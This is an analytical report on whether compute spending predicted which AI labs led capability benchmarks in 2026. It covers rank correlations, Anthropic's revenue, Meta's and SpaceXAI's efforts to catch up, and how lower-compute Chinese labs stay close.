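A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). July is the best date to work through, because the published scores fix the place of all five labs:

| Lab | Rank by compute | Rank by score | Difference *d* | *d*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
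| Google DeepMind | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18. With *n* = 5 labs, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 18}{5\times 24} = 0.1$$

This is close to no relation. For January the correlation is much higher, at 0.8, assuming that SpaceXAI ranked fourth and Meta fifth. That order is almost certain, because Meta's newest models were still the Llama 4 series, whose release Kan and colleagues call "disastrous". For November the correlation is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on whether Meta or SpaceXAI was ahead.

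January's correlation of 0.8 is the highest of the three dates, but it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Five labs can finish in 120 different orders. A correlation of 0.8 or more requires the squared differences in rank to add up to 4 or less, which happens in 8 of those orders. One matches the compute ranking exactly, four swap a single pair of neighbours, and three swap two separate pairs. If compute had nothing to do with the scores and every order were equally likely, a correlation at least this high would therefore turn up about 7% of the time. July's 0.1 or better would turn up in 57 of the 120 orders, or nearly half. Pooling the dates would not give a stronger result, because they involve the same five labs and a lab that does well in January tends to do well in July.

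The compute ranking is also uncertain. If DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, which is well within Epoch AI's ranges, July's correlation would fall from 0.1 to −0.2. By November the ranking was nearly a year old. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and the other labs were growing too. It makes sense to compare scores with earlier compute, because turning chips into a model takes months, but nobody knows how much earlier.

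I don't think the weak correlation shows that compute is unimportant. Epoch AI picked these five labs because they have the most compute, which removes nearly all of the variation that makes compute a good predictor elsewhere. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If the labs' training runs differed by the same ratios, the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated would put OpenAI only about 3 points ahead of Anthropic and 9 ahead of SpaceXAI, assuming each rival scored 50%. Differences in efficiency could easily hide gaps of that size. So I would expect compute to predict the order of these five labs badly, even if it matters as much as that regression implies.

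Compute budgets are better at predicting which labs are in the leading group. In January and November, the top three labs on the index were the three with the most compute. Such a match would happen by chance one time in ten. The pattern did not hold in July, when Google had dropped out of the top three and China's Moonshot AI was third, with far less compute than any of the five American labs.

January's order predicted the later orders better than compute did. Its correlation with the July order was 0.6, compared with 0.1 for compute, and its correlation with the November order was 0.8 or 0.9, compared with 0.6 or 0.7. This comparison also needs caution because it covers only five labs, but it counts somewhat against the claim that spending is the best single fact to know about a lab. A lab's last model may be more informative, since it already reflects the lab's compute and everything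 else the lab is good at.

### How Anthropic's models paid for its compute

Anthropic is one of the three largest users of compute partly because its models are good, so some of the link between compute and scores comes from good models leading to more compute, which doesn't support the theory that money decides which lab leads.

In January 2026, Anthropic's best model was a point behind OpenAI's. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute and annualised revenue (the current monthly rate times twelve) of $9 billion. *SemiAnalysis: Meta AI could overtake Google within half a year*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $3 billion in January, $7 billion in February and $11 billion in March. It was above $60 billion by July. Bu attributes the growth to Claude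 Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose appeal depends on the model being good at code.

*Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had also taken on about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

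Some of that capacity comes from a competitor. Kan and colleagues estimate that SpaceXAI sells Anthropic and Google $26 billion of computing capacity a year. SpaceXAI had built data centres quickly and Anthropic had customers waiting, so the lab with the better-selling model got the use of the chips.

The order of events (strong model, then revenue, then compute) is decent evidence that quality can bring in money, but Anthropic had already needed billions from investors to build the strong model. Current revenue can't cover the new commitments of $895 billion, which equal about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's pace, so Anthropic is relying on growth and on people willing to finance it. Those people are presumably betting on the quality of its models too.

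Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Because customers and researchers compete for the same chips, a lab's total compute can rise sharply while its researchers get little of the increase.

This makes it risky to conclude much from a single year's figures. If Anthropic has both the best model and the most compute in late 2027, someone who sees only that year's figures might conclude that compute gave it the best model. The tables above avoid part of the problem by comparing compute in December 2025 with later scores, but labs had some of that compute because their earlier models had succeeded. This is certainly true of OpenAI, given how much money ChatGPT attracted.

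Google and Meta are more useful here, because advertising pays for much of their compute whether or not their models are good. In 2026, Google was third in January, first in February, behind all four others by July, first again at the end of October and third in November. Meta spent heavily but never led. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but their results don't suggest that money from outside the AI business reliably secures first place.

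### Who got there first

A lab can have the best model today and still have spent the year catching up. Epoch AI's own index is helpful for this question, because it places models from different dates on one scale. Epoch AI's list of records shows eight new highs between August 2025 and June 2026:

| Date | Model | Lab | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
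| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |

OpenAI, with probably the largest fleet, set six of the eight records and held the top score for 283 of the 306 days between the first and the last. This is the best evidence here that the lab with the most compute gets there first. But it differs from the other index, on which Google led in February, perhaps partly because four of OpenAI's six records belong to "Pro" versions, which use more compute on each answer.

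The leads were short, and each new record was only slightly higher than the last. On 5 February, the day GPT-5.3 Codex set its record of 156.2, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6. Epoch AI's range for Opus 4.6 is 152.3 to 163.1, so nobody can say with confidence which model was better. OpenAI passed 160 in April, and Anthropic had done so by 9 June, at most 47 days later.

Individual breakthroughs are easier to date. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Google had one by that December and Anthropic by the following February. In 2026 the labs turned their models on open problems in mathematics and in complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs:

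| Result | First to publish | Next lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under a smooth outside force | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 | – |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October 2026 | Anthropic, within days |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, 23 November 2026 | OpenAI, the same day |
| The invariant subspace problem has a negative answer | Anthropic, 2 December 2026 | – |
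| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory | Google DeepMind, 2 December 2026 | – |

The Navier–Stokes result is the most direct example of how compute can help a lab get there first. *Why would you ruin your career?* (*Live Science*, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of agent time, which few organisations could spare. Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, an idea from outside the company started the search.

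The two results in complexity theory were close to ties. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI published its refutation first, but Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Which lab was first depends on whether discovery or publication counts, and OpenAI may also have had its proof for some time before publishing it.

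Anthropic released its proof of VP ≠ VNP first and OpenAI followed, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. It is the claim that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, can't be worked out with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

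Ties like these suggest that a moderate advantage in compute does not give a lab a long head start. But they may make the labs look closer than they are. A lab that hears of a rival's result can rush to publish one it was still checking, or set its own agents to work on a problem it now knows can be solved. The labs also choose which problems to attack and which successes to announce, so the table is not a random sample of what they can do. Still, every first in the table came from one of the three labs with the most compute, as did first place on the index.

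### The forecast that Meta would pass Google

On 9 July 2026, Kan and colleagues said it was "very possible" that Meta would be better than Google within six months. Their forecast tests how well one can predict a lab's progress from its resources. Bu's article reported it more firmly, as a prediction that Meta would overtake Google in that time.

The argument rested on three inputs, and Kan and colleagues could project compute most exactly. SemiAnalysis expected Meta to have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, with five sites of a gigawatt or more under way, although a good part of that compute would go to recommending posts and generating advertisements. Meta had also moved about 3,000 engineers to writing practice tasks for its models and hired well-known researchers from its rivals. Kan and colleagues found Meta's current model unremarkable when they tested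 it, but argued for judging the company by its rate of improvement instead. They added that success was "far from guaranteed".

Within days, Meta led the Artificial Analysis index, with 51 to Google's 50 or less. Its lead had grown by early September, when it scored 48 on a newer version of the index and Google's best model scored no more than 41. On 30 September Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its first large proprietary model in more than seven months, which scored 53. Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher.

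The forecast was correct for about twelve weeks, but as of early December it no longer was. Its six months end on 9 January 2027. To be ahead again by then, Meta would have to raise its October score by at least ten points, even if Google released nothing else. Meta could do better on other tests. In late October, its Muse Wonder still beat Gemini 4 Carbon on simulated office projects, by 1,659 rating points to 1,609. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 also beat Gemini 4 Carbon on those projects.

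SemiAnalysis's *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. It calls Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement "but still overrated", and ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of the Anthropic model that leads the Artificial Analysis index.

The forecast seems to have mistaken a long gap between Google's releases for a decline. Google had about 1.6 times as much compute as Meta at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. A forecast based on compute alone would have kept Google ahead of Meta, which would have been wrong all summer but correct by October.

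## What happened when Meta and xAI spent their way towards the frontier?

Meta was able to pass Google in the summer of 2026 because its models had improved a great deal in a year. So had the models of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. At the start of 2026 both labs were behind, and both had owners willing to spend tens of billions of dollars to catch up. The two labs' histories give some idea of what that much money buys and how long it takes to work, which a ranking can't show.

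### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released two open-weight Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. They scored 13 and 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta advertised Maverick's high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, but it had entered a special version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta postponed a third, much larger model, Behemoth.

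A shortage of chips doesn't explain why Llama 4 failed to take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. Much of it went to choosing posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and outsiders don't know how much the Llama team got. But Meta had been releasing large language models for two years by then, and it could have given the team more chips. So Llama 4 is a fairly good counterexample to the claim that money is enough to lead.

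### A new team

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion. Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. He had sold data to frontier labs but had never run one when Zuckerberg made him chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

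Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on large models, got a package worth more than $200 million over several years. That is a lot for one employee but little compared with the cost of chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, about 190 times as much as Pang's package. If one person's judgement made such a site 1% more productive, that would be worth $380 million.

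Many of the recruits joined TBD Lab, a group of about 50 people that Meta set apart from its older AI teams. Zuckerberg called it "a group science project" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). The group had few layers of management, and he set it no deadlines because nobody knows in advance how long research will take. In August Meta froze hiring and split its AI staff into four teams, with TBD Lab at the core and the others working on products, infrastructure and longer-term projects.

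Meta lost experienced people while it was offering record pay to new ones, and it probably lost some know-how with them. Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI after less than a month. Rishabh Agarwal, who had come from Google DeepMind in April, also left, although Meta said he had never started at TBD Lab. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its other AI teams but none from TBD Lab, and Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. In November Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

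### Compute per researcher

When Wang and Zuckerberg explain the advantages of the new lab, they stress compute per researcher as well as the total. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised that it would have by far the most in the industry. The idea is simple:

$$\text{compute per researcher}=\frac{\text{experiment compute}}{\text{number of researchers who share it}}$$

A rough calculation shows why a researcher would care how many people share a lab's chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta Superintelligence Labs had a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a tenth of them, a fraction chosen only for illustration, went to experiments at TBD Lab, each of its 50 members would have 2,000. An experiment with a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute takes 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and 2,000 H100s running at 35% of peak speed would finish it in three and a half days. If 1,000 people shared the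 same chips, each would have 100, and the same experiment would take about ten weeks.

A researcher who gets an answer in days can drop a bad idea and try the next one. A high ratio of chips to researchers also helps with recruitment, since a researcher who has to queue for chips at another lab has a reason to move besides the pay. The ratio also helps explain how Meta could cut jobs while spending more than ever, because removing people raises it just as buying chips does.

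But the ratio doesn't measure how many experiments a lab can run in total. In the example, the 1,000 people run exactly as many experiments as the 50, but they run more at once and each takes longer. The small group learns faster from each result and has less to coordinate, but it has fewer ideas to choose from and fewer people to notice a mistake. Meta was betting that it could hire 50 people whose ideas were much better than average.

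### Muse Spark

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) treated the release as a test of Zuckerberg's whole effort. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

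The rise from Maverick's 18 to Muse Spark's 52 overstates the new team's achievement, because part of it came from adopting a method that the other leading labs already used. The Llama 4 models answered immediately, whereas Muse Spark is a reasoning model. OpenAI had made that change a year and a half earlier.

Meta also reworked its model's design, pre-training and data selection, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta says Muse Spark can match Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute.

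It is harder to say how much credit the new team deserves for this efficiency gain. Several estimates of the whole field's efficiency growth fall between 3 and 10 times a year, so a lab that had merely kept up with its rivals would have made much of the same gain between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Meta had not kept up, and it hired people from labs that had, so some of what it bought was probably knowledge that already existed elsewhere.

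The original Muse Spark was weaker at agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task with many steps. On GDPval-AA, which gives models chess-style ratings for realistic office work, it scored 1,427, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4. Meta quickly improved the model's scores. On a revised version of the test, the original scored 1,144 and the July update 1,376 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). The August update scored 1,631 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026) and the September update 1,709 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, the September model would beat the original April model in about 96% of comparisons.

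Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 45% to 38% over the first two updates, at least partly because the newer models declined to answer more often, so the drop doesn't show that they knew less. But rapid gains in practical tasks with none in recall suggest that most of the progress came from training on tasks after pre-training. That would fit with Kan and colleagues' report that Meta had moved 3,000 engineers to writing practice tasks, an expense that a count of chips leaves out.

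By 2 September, Meta was close to the top. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A stronger setting, open only to selected partners, scored 62. Wang told Bloomberg that the model was "competitive" with Fable 5.1 and "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Artificial Analysis' scores show a rough tie with OpenAI's model and a clear gap to Anthropic's.

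Muse Spark 1.3 was also cheap for customers, at $0.55 per index task compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Meta can afford to sell below cost because of its advertising income, so the low price is weak evidence that its models were cheap to run.

### Muse Wonder

On 12 October Meta released a much larger model in two versions, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. It trained them at Prometheus, its gigawatt data centre. Wang told Fried (2026) that they were "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world" (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). In Meta's own benchmarks, they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

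The first independent score was nearly as good. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, and Wonder Full's score dropped to 50 or less while GPT-6 Astra's rose to 57. Wonder Full had gone from three points ahead of OpenAI's model to at least seven behind, though neither model was known to have changed.

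The change of tests may have hurt Meta in two ways. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, where Meta's models had improved the most, and the coding test SciCode, where Muse Spark 1.1 had ranked third overall. It also moved most of the index to tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for. Meta had said that the Wonder models did especially well on unfamiliar tasks, and the lower score casts some doubt on that. Wonder Full is still a strong model for some purposes, since it came first on GDP.pdf, one of the three remaining tests of office work.

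In November, the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44 at a cost of $6.95 per index task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). On the same version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 for $6.24 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27, so someone choosing by this index alone had no reason to pay for Muse Wonder. The scores support the claim that Meta is near the frontier, but not that it has caught up.

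Meta said in July that its AI-related spending could reach $145 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had raised about that much in total by October. Not all of Meta's money goes to its lab, but Meta is clearly not getting more per dollar than Anthropic.

### Colossus

xAI's early strength was construction. In 2024 it filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, by its own count, and called the result Colossus. Epoch AI's rule of thumb allows 150 days just to get from a finished roof to first operation.

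xAI's spending on chips seemed to work. When the company released Grok 4 in July 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked it above every other model, according to Scientific American. xAI was about two years old and had spent its way to first place, which is the best evidence from either lab that money can buy the lead. That lead lasted about a month, until OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with less training compute.

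xAI then lost many of the people who had built Grok. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left in August 2025. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within days of each other in February 2026, by which time half of the twelve-member founding team had gone. More departures followed, including much of the pre-training team. It would be easy to blame these losses for the lab's decline, but people also leave because a lab is declining, and some of the founders had reasons of their own, such as illness or a new business.

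By April 2026 xAI was well behind in coding, the most valuable use of AI at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better. Some xAI staff were writing code with Claude.

Colossus had problems too. In June, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had tried to connect the site, now called Colossus 1, to two other campuses more than ten miles away and run into delays on the network. Constantin (2026), who summarised the report in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, adds that the site had ageing network equipment and a mix of Nvidia chip generations.

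Those are serious faults for training. In a large run, each chip handles part of the work on a single model, and the chips have to exchange results after every step. One slow link or chip can hold up the whole run. If half of the chips are twice as fast as the others and each gets an equal share of the work, the fast ones sit idle half the time, and the fleet does only two thirds of the work it could. Engineers can give the faster chips more to do, but that makes the software more complicated and more prone to failure.

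Measuring compute in H100-equivalents hides this problem, because it adds up the speed of every chip as if all of them could work on the same job. A lab with three mismatched sites can have the same total as a lab with one large uniform site, but it can't train the same model.

Serving customers is much less demanding, since a single request needs only a few chips in one place. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and had newer sites that used only Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. The fast construction that made Colossus famous may have contributed to its faults, because a company that installs whatever chips it can get soonest is likely to end up with a mixture.

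### Grok's recovery

To address its weakness in coding, SpaceX announced a deal in April 2026 to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool and had trained its own coding models. The deal could cost $60 billion, more than four times what Meta paid for its share of Scale. SpaceX would get Cursor's staff and a product that programmers already used.

On 8 July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk called it "an Opus-class model", meaning as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus. It came close, scoring 54 on the Intelligence Index to Claude Opus 4.8's 56. But Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

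Grok 4.5 came only eleven weeks after the Cursor announcement. That is enough time to improve the later stages of training but probably not to design and train a large model from scratch, so SpaceXAI must have already had much of the work under way. Cursor may have contributed more to the later stages of training than to the base model.

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August with a score of 61, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gain of 5 points over Grok 4.5 and 23 over Grok 4.3. On long office projects, Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, compared with about 103 for Claude Opus 5, and read a quarter as much text as Claude did.

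Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported Musk's prediction that the next version of Grok would "exceed all current models", but Grok 4.7 did not. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (21 September 2026) describes a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks. In the company's comparison of four models on seven tests, Grok 4.7 came first on two, electrical engineering and legal work, and did worse than Claude Fable 5.1 on four. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier.

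Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* now gives that model 31 points, down from 61. The drop reflects harder tests, but the model, which had tied for third place, has also quickly fallen below the median of 43 for models in its broad price range.

### Renting chips to rivals

SpaceX's compute rental business has grown faster than Grok. By November 2026, Anthropic was paying it about $3.1 billion a month and Google about $800 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026). Together they were paying about $47 billion a year, compared with the $26 billion that Kan and colleagues had estimated in July. At that rate, fifteen or sixteen months of rent would cover the price of Cursor. SpaceX now gets more than half of its revenue from renting out compute, according to *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen,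 2026).

The title of that article comes from Musk, who briefly gave an internal chat group a name to that effect. He has also expressed concern inside the company that its AI work is lagging. The chat name alone would be weak evidence, since it may be partly a joke or a way to goad the staff, but his decisions are consistent with it. He has pressed technical staff to think about revenue per GPU (the type of chip Nvidia sells) ahead of benchmark results. In September the company ended its AI tutoring programme and disbanded the team behind Grok's image and video tools. It also moved people from another project, Digital Optimus, to Grok's core functions.

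Revenue per GPU is a hard standard for a lab that is behind to meet. Anthropic can pay a high rent for chips because its models attract customers, and SpaceXAI gives up that rent on each chip it keeps for its own research. The better a rival's models are, the more it costs to keep competing with them. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX equal more than half of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter, so the two companies depend heavily on each other.

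SpaceX still plans to spend $74 billion on new sites in Texas and Arizona. It may use them to train better models of its own or rent them out. Either way, the number of data centres it has will be a poor predictor of how good Grok is going to be.

### How close the two labs came

The index changed several times in 2026, but each lab's distance from first place gives a rough common measure:

| Date in 2026 | Top score | Meta's distance from it | SpaceXAI's distance from it |
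| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 July | 60 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 5 August | 61 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 September | 66 | 4 (partners' preview) | 5 |
| 13 October | 58 | 2 | – |
| 27 October | 58 | 8 or more | 8 or more |

Meta reached fourth place ten months after the Scale deal and tied OpenAI's best model five months later. SpaceXAI returned to a similar position about a year after GPT-5 matched Grok 4. For that brief period in late summer, spending had gotten both labs the position their owners wanted. Neither took first place on this index in 2026, and both had fallen further behind by the end of October.

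People close to the industry had doubts even at the high point. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the frontier labs, both in its models and how it developed them. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said of the two companies, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic". OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models they had not released, which the index leaves out but both comments allow for.

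It is also unclear how much of the recovery required such heavy spending. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed in July that four labs had come within ten points of first place since early June: Meta, SpaceXAI, and the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which have far less to spend. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, ahead of both American labs. Perhaps Meta and SpaceXAI would have caught up nearly as far on smaller budgets, or perhaps Moonshot caught up only because others had paid for the discoveries it used.

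Chips were probably not what Meta and xAI lacked most when they fell behind. Meta had one of the world's largest fleets when it released Llama 4, and xAI had Colossus while its own staff were turning to Claude. Zuckerberg responded by paying to recruit researchers and a leader, and Musk by buying a company with a good product. Those choices suggest that both men thought a lack of people and know-how was the bigger problem. Their models improved afterwards, but both companies were adding chips throughout, so their histories don't show how much of the improvement came from the new people and how much from the new compute.

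Comparing Muse Spark with Muse Wonder comes closest to isolating the effect of scale, because the same lab made both within a few months. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 on 2 September, but on an older version of the index. On the newer version that replaced it within days, Meta scored 48, then 56 in October with Wonder Full. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in both early September and October, which suggests that Meta's 48 and 56 are comparable. A much larger model, from a gigawatt data centre, was therefore about eight points better. Some of that gain must have come from six more weeks of work on data and training methods, so scale itself probably contributed less.

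## How do labs with a tenth of the compute stay close?

In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI ranked ahead of Meta and SpaceXAI, which were spending tens of billions of dollars to catch up with the leading labs. Moonshot is a compute-poor lab, meaning it has roughly a tenth or less of the leading labs' compute. So are most Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

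### The size of the handicap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap to each company separately was wider. The three companies' expenses allow a rough breakdown, if one scales MiniMax's nine months and Z.ai's six months up to a full year:

| Anthropic's 2025 spending as a multiple of | MiniMax's | Z.ai's |
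| --- | --- | --- |
| All compute | 28 | 18 |
| Research and development compute | 22 | 11 |
| Final training runs | 9 | 9 |

The last row assumes that Anthropic put 9.6% of its research compute into final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. All the multiples are probably somewhat too high, because the Chinese figures stop partway through a year in which spending was growing.

The gap is smaller for final training runs because the poorer labs serve fewer customers and put a larger share of their research compute into the models they release. So a lab with a twentieth of Anthropic's compute budget may train a model with a ninth of the compute Anthropic uses for its own. That leaves less for everything else. Anthropic outspent MiniMax by about 25 to 1 on experiments and other research.

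### How close they came

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in mid-July, which put Moonshot third among labs, behind Anthropic (60) and OpenAI (59). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the most expensive any Chinese lab had sold (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*). On a private test of long office tasks, it earned 1,543 rating points, between Claude Fable 5 (1,574) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501), though it took nearly an hour per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Kimi K3*).

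Moonshot lost third place within weeks, but its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came about as close to the leader in October. It scored 55, three points behind, and ranked fourth of 215 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Four days after the model's launch, the gap widened to 12 points under version 5 of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one of the new version's tests, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, but it was far behind on scientific research tasks, scoring 34% to GPT-6 Astra's 63%. By mid-November it was about 19 points behind the top score.

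Measuring the gap in time avoids some of the problems caused by changing tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. At release, the lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. No newer open model had replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December 2026, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

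He counted from the day a lab released a model's weights. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before that, so Moonshot took only 52 days to offer a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1. However, the leading labs may have had equally good models in private for months.

The lag doesn't seem to be heading for zero. Dborin's *Prediction* (June 2026) extended the recent trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that open models would draw level on 3 December. Raschka later measured a 93-day lag on that day. Dborin doubted the forecast from the start. Across 18 separate tests, he found an average lag of just under five months, which had hardly changed in two years.

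### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI considers three ways for a poorer lab to get more from its compute: inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if every lab's efficiency doubles.

DeepSeek is probably the best-known inventor among the poor labs. One of its methods, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Developers had often trained a second large model to predict how well an answer would score, so that they could reward answers that beat the prediction. DeepSeek got rid of the second model. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average:

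$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A*ᵢ is +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one.

DeepSeek also invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model keeps in memory about the text so far, so processing long texts takes fewer computing resources. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 on two design changes of its own, according to its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*.

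A shortage of chips may encourage this kind of work. A poor lab has to save compute and loses less money if a risky idea fails, while a lab with much larger runs has good reason to stay with a recipe it trusts.

But rich labs can run far more experiments, and some improvements help more at large scale. Rich labs can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and concludes that rich labs probably invent faster.

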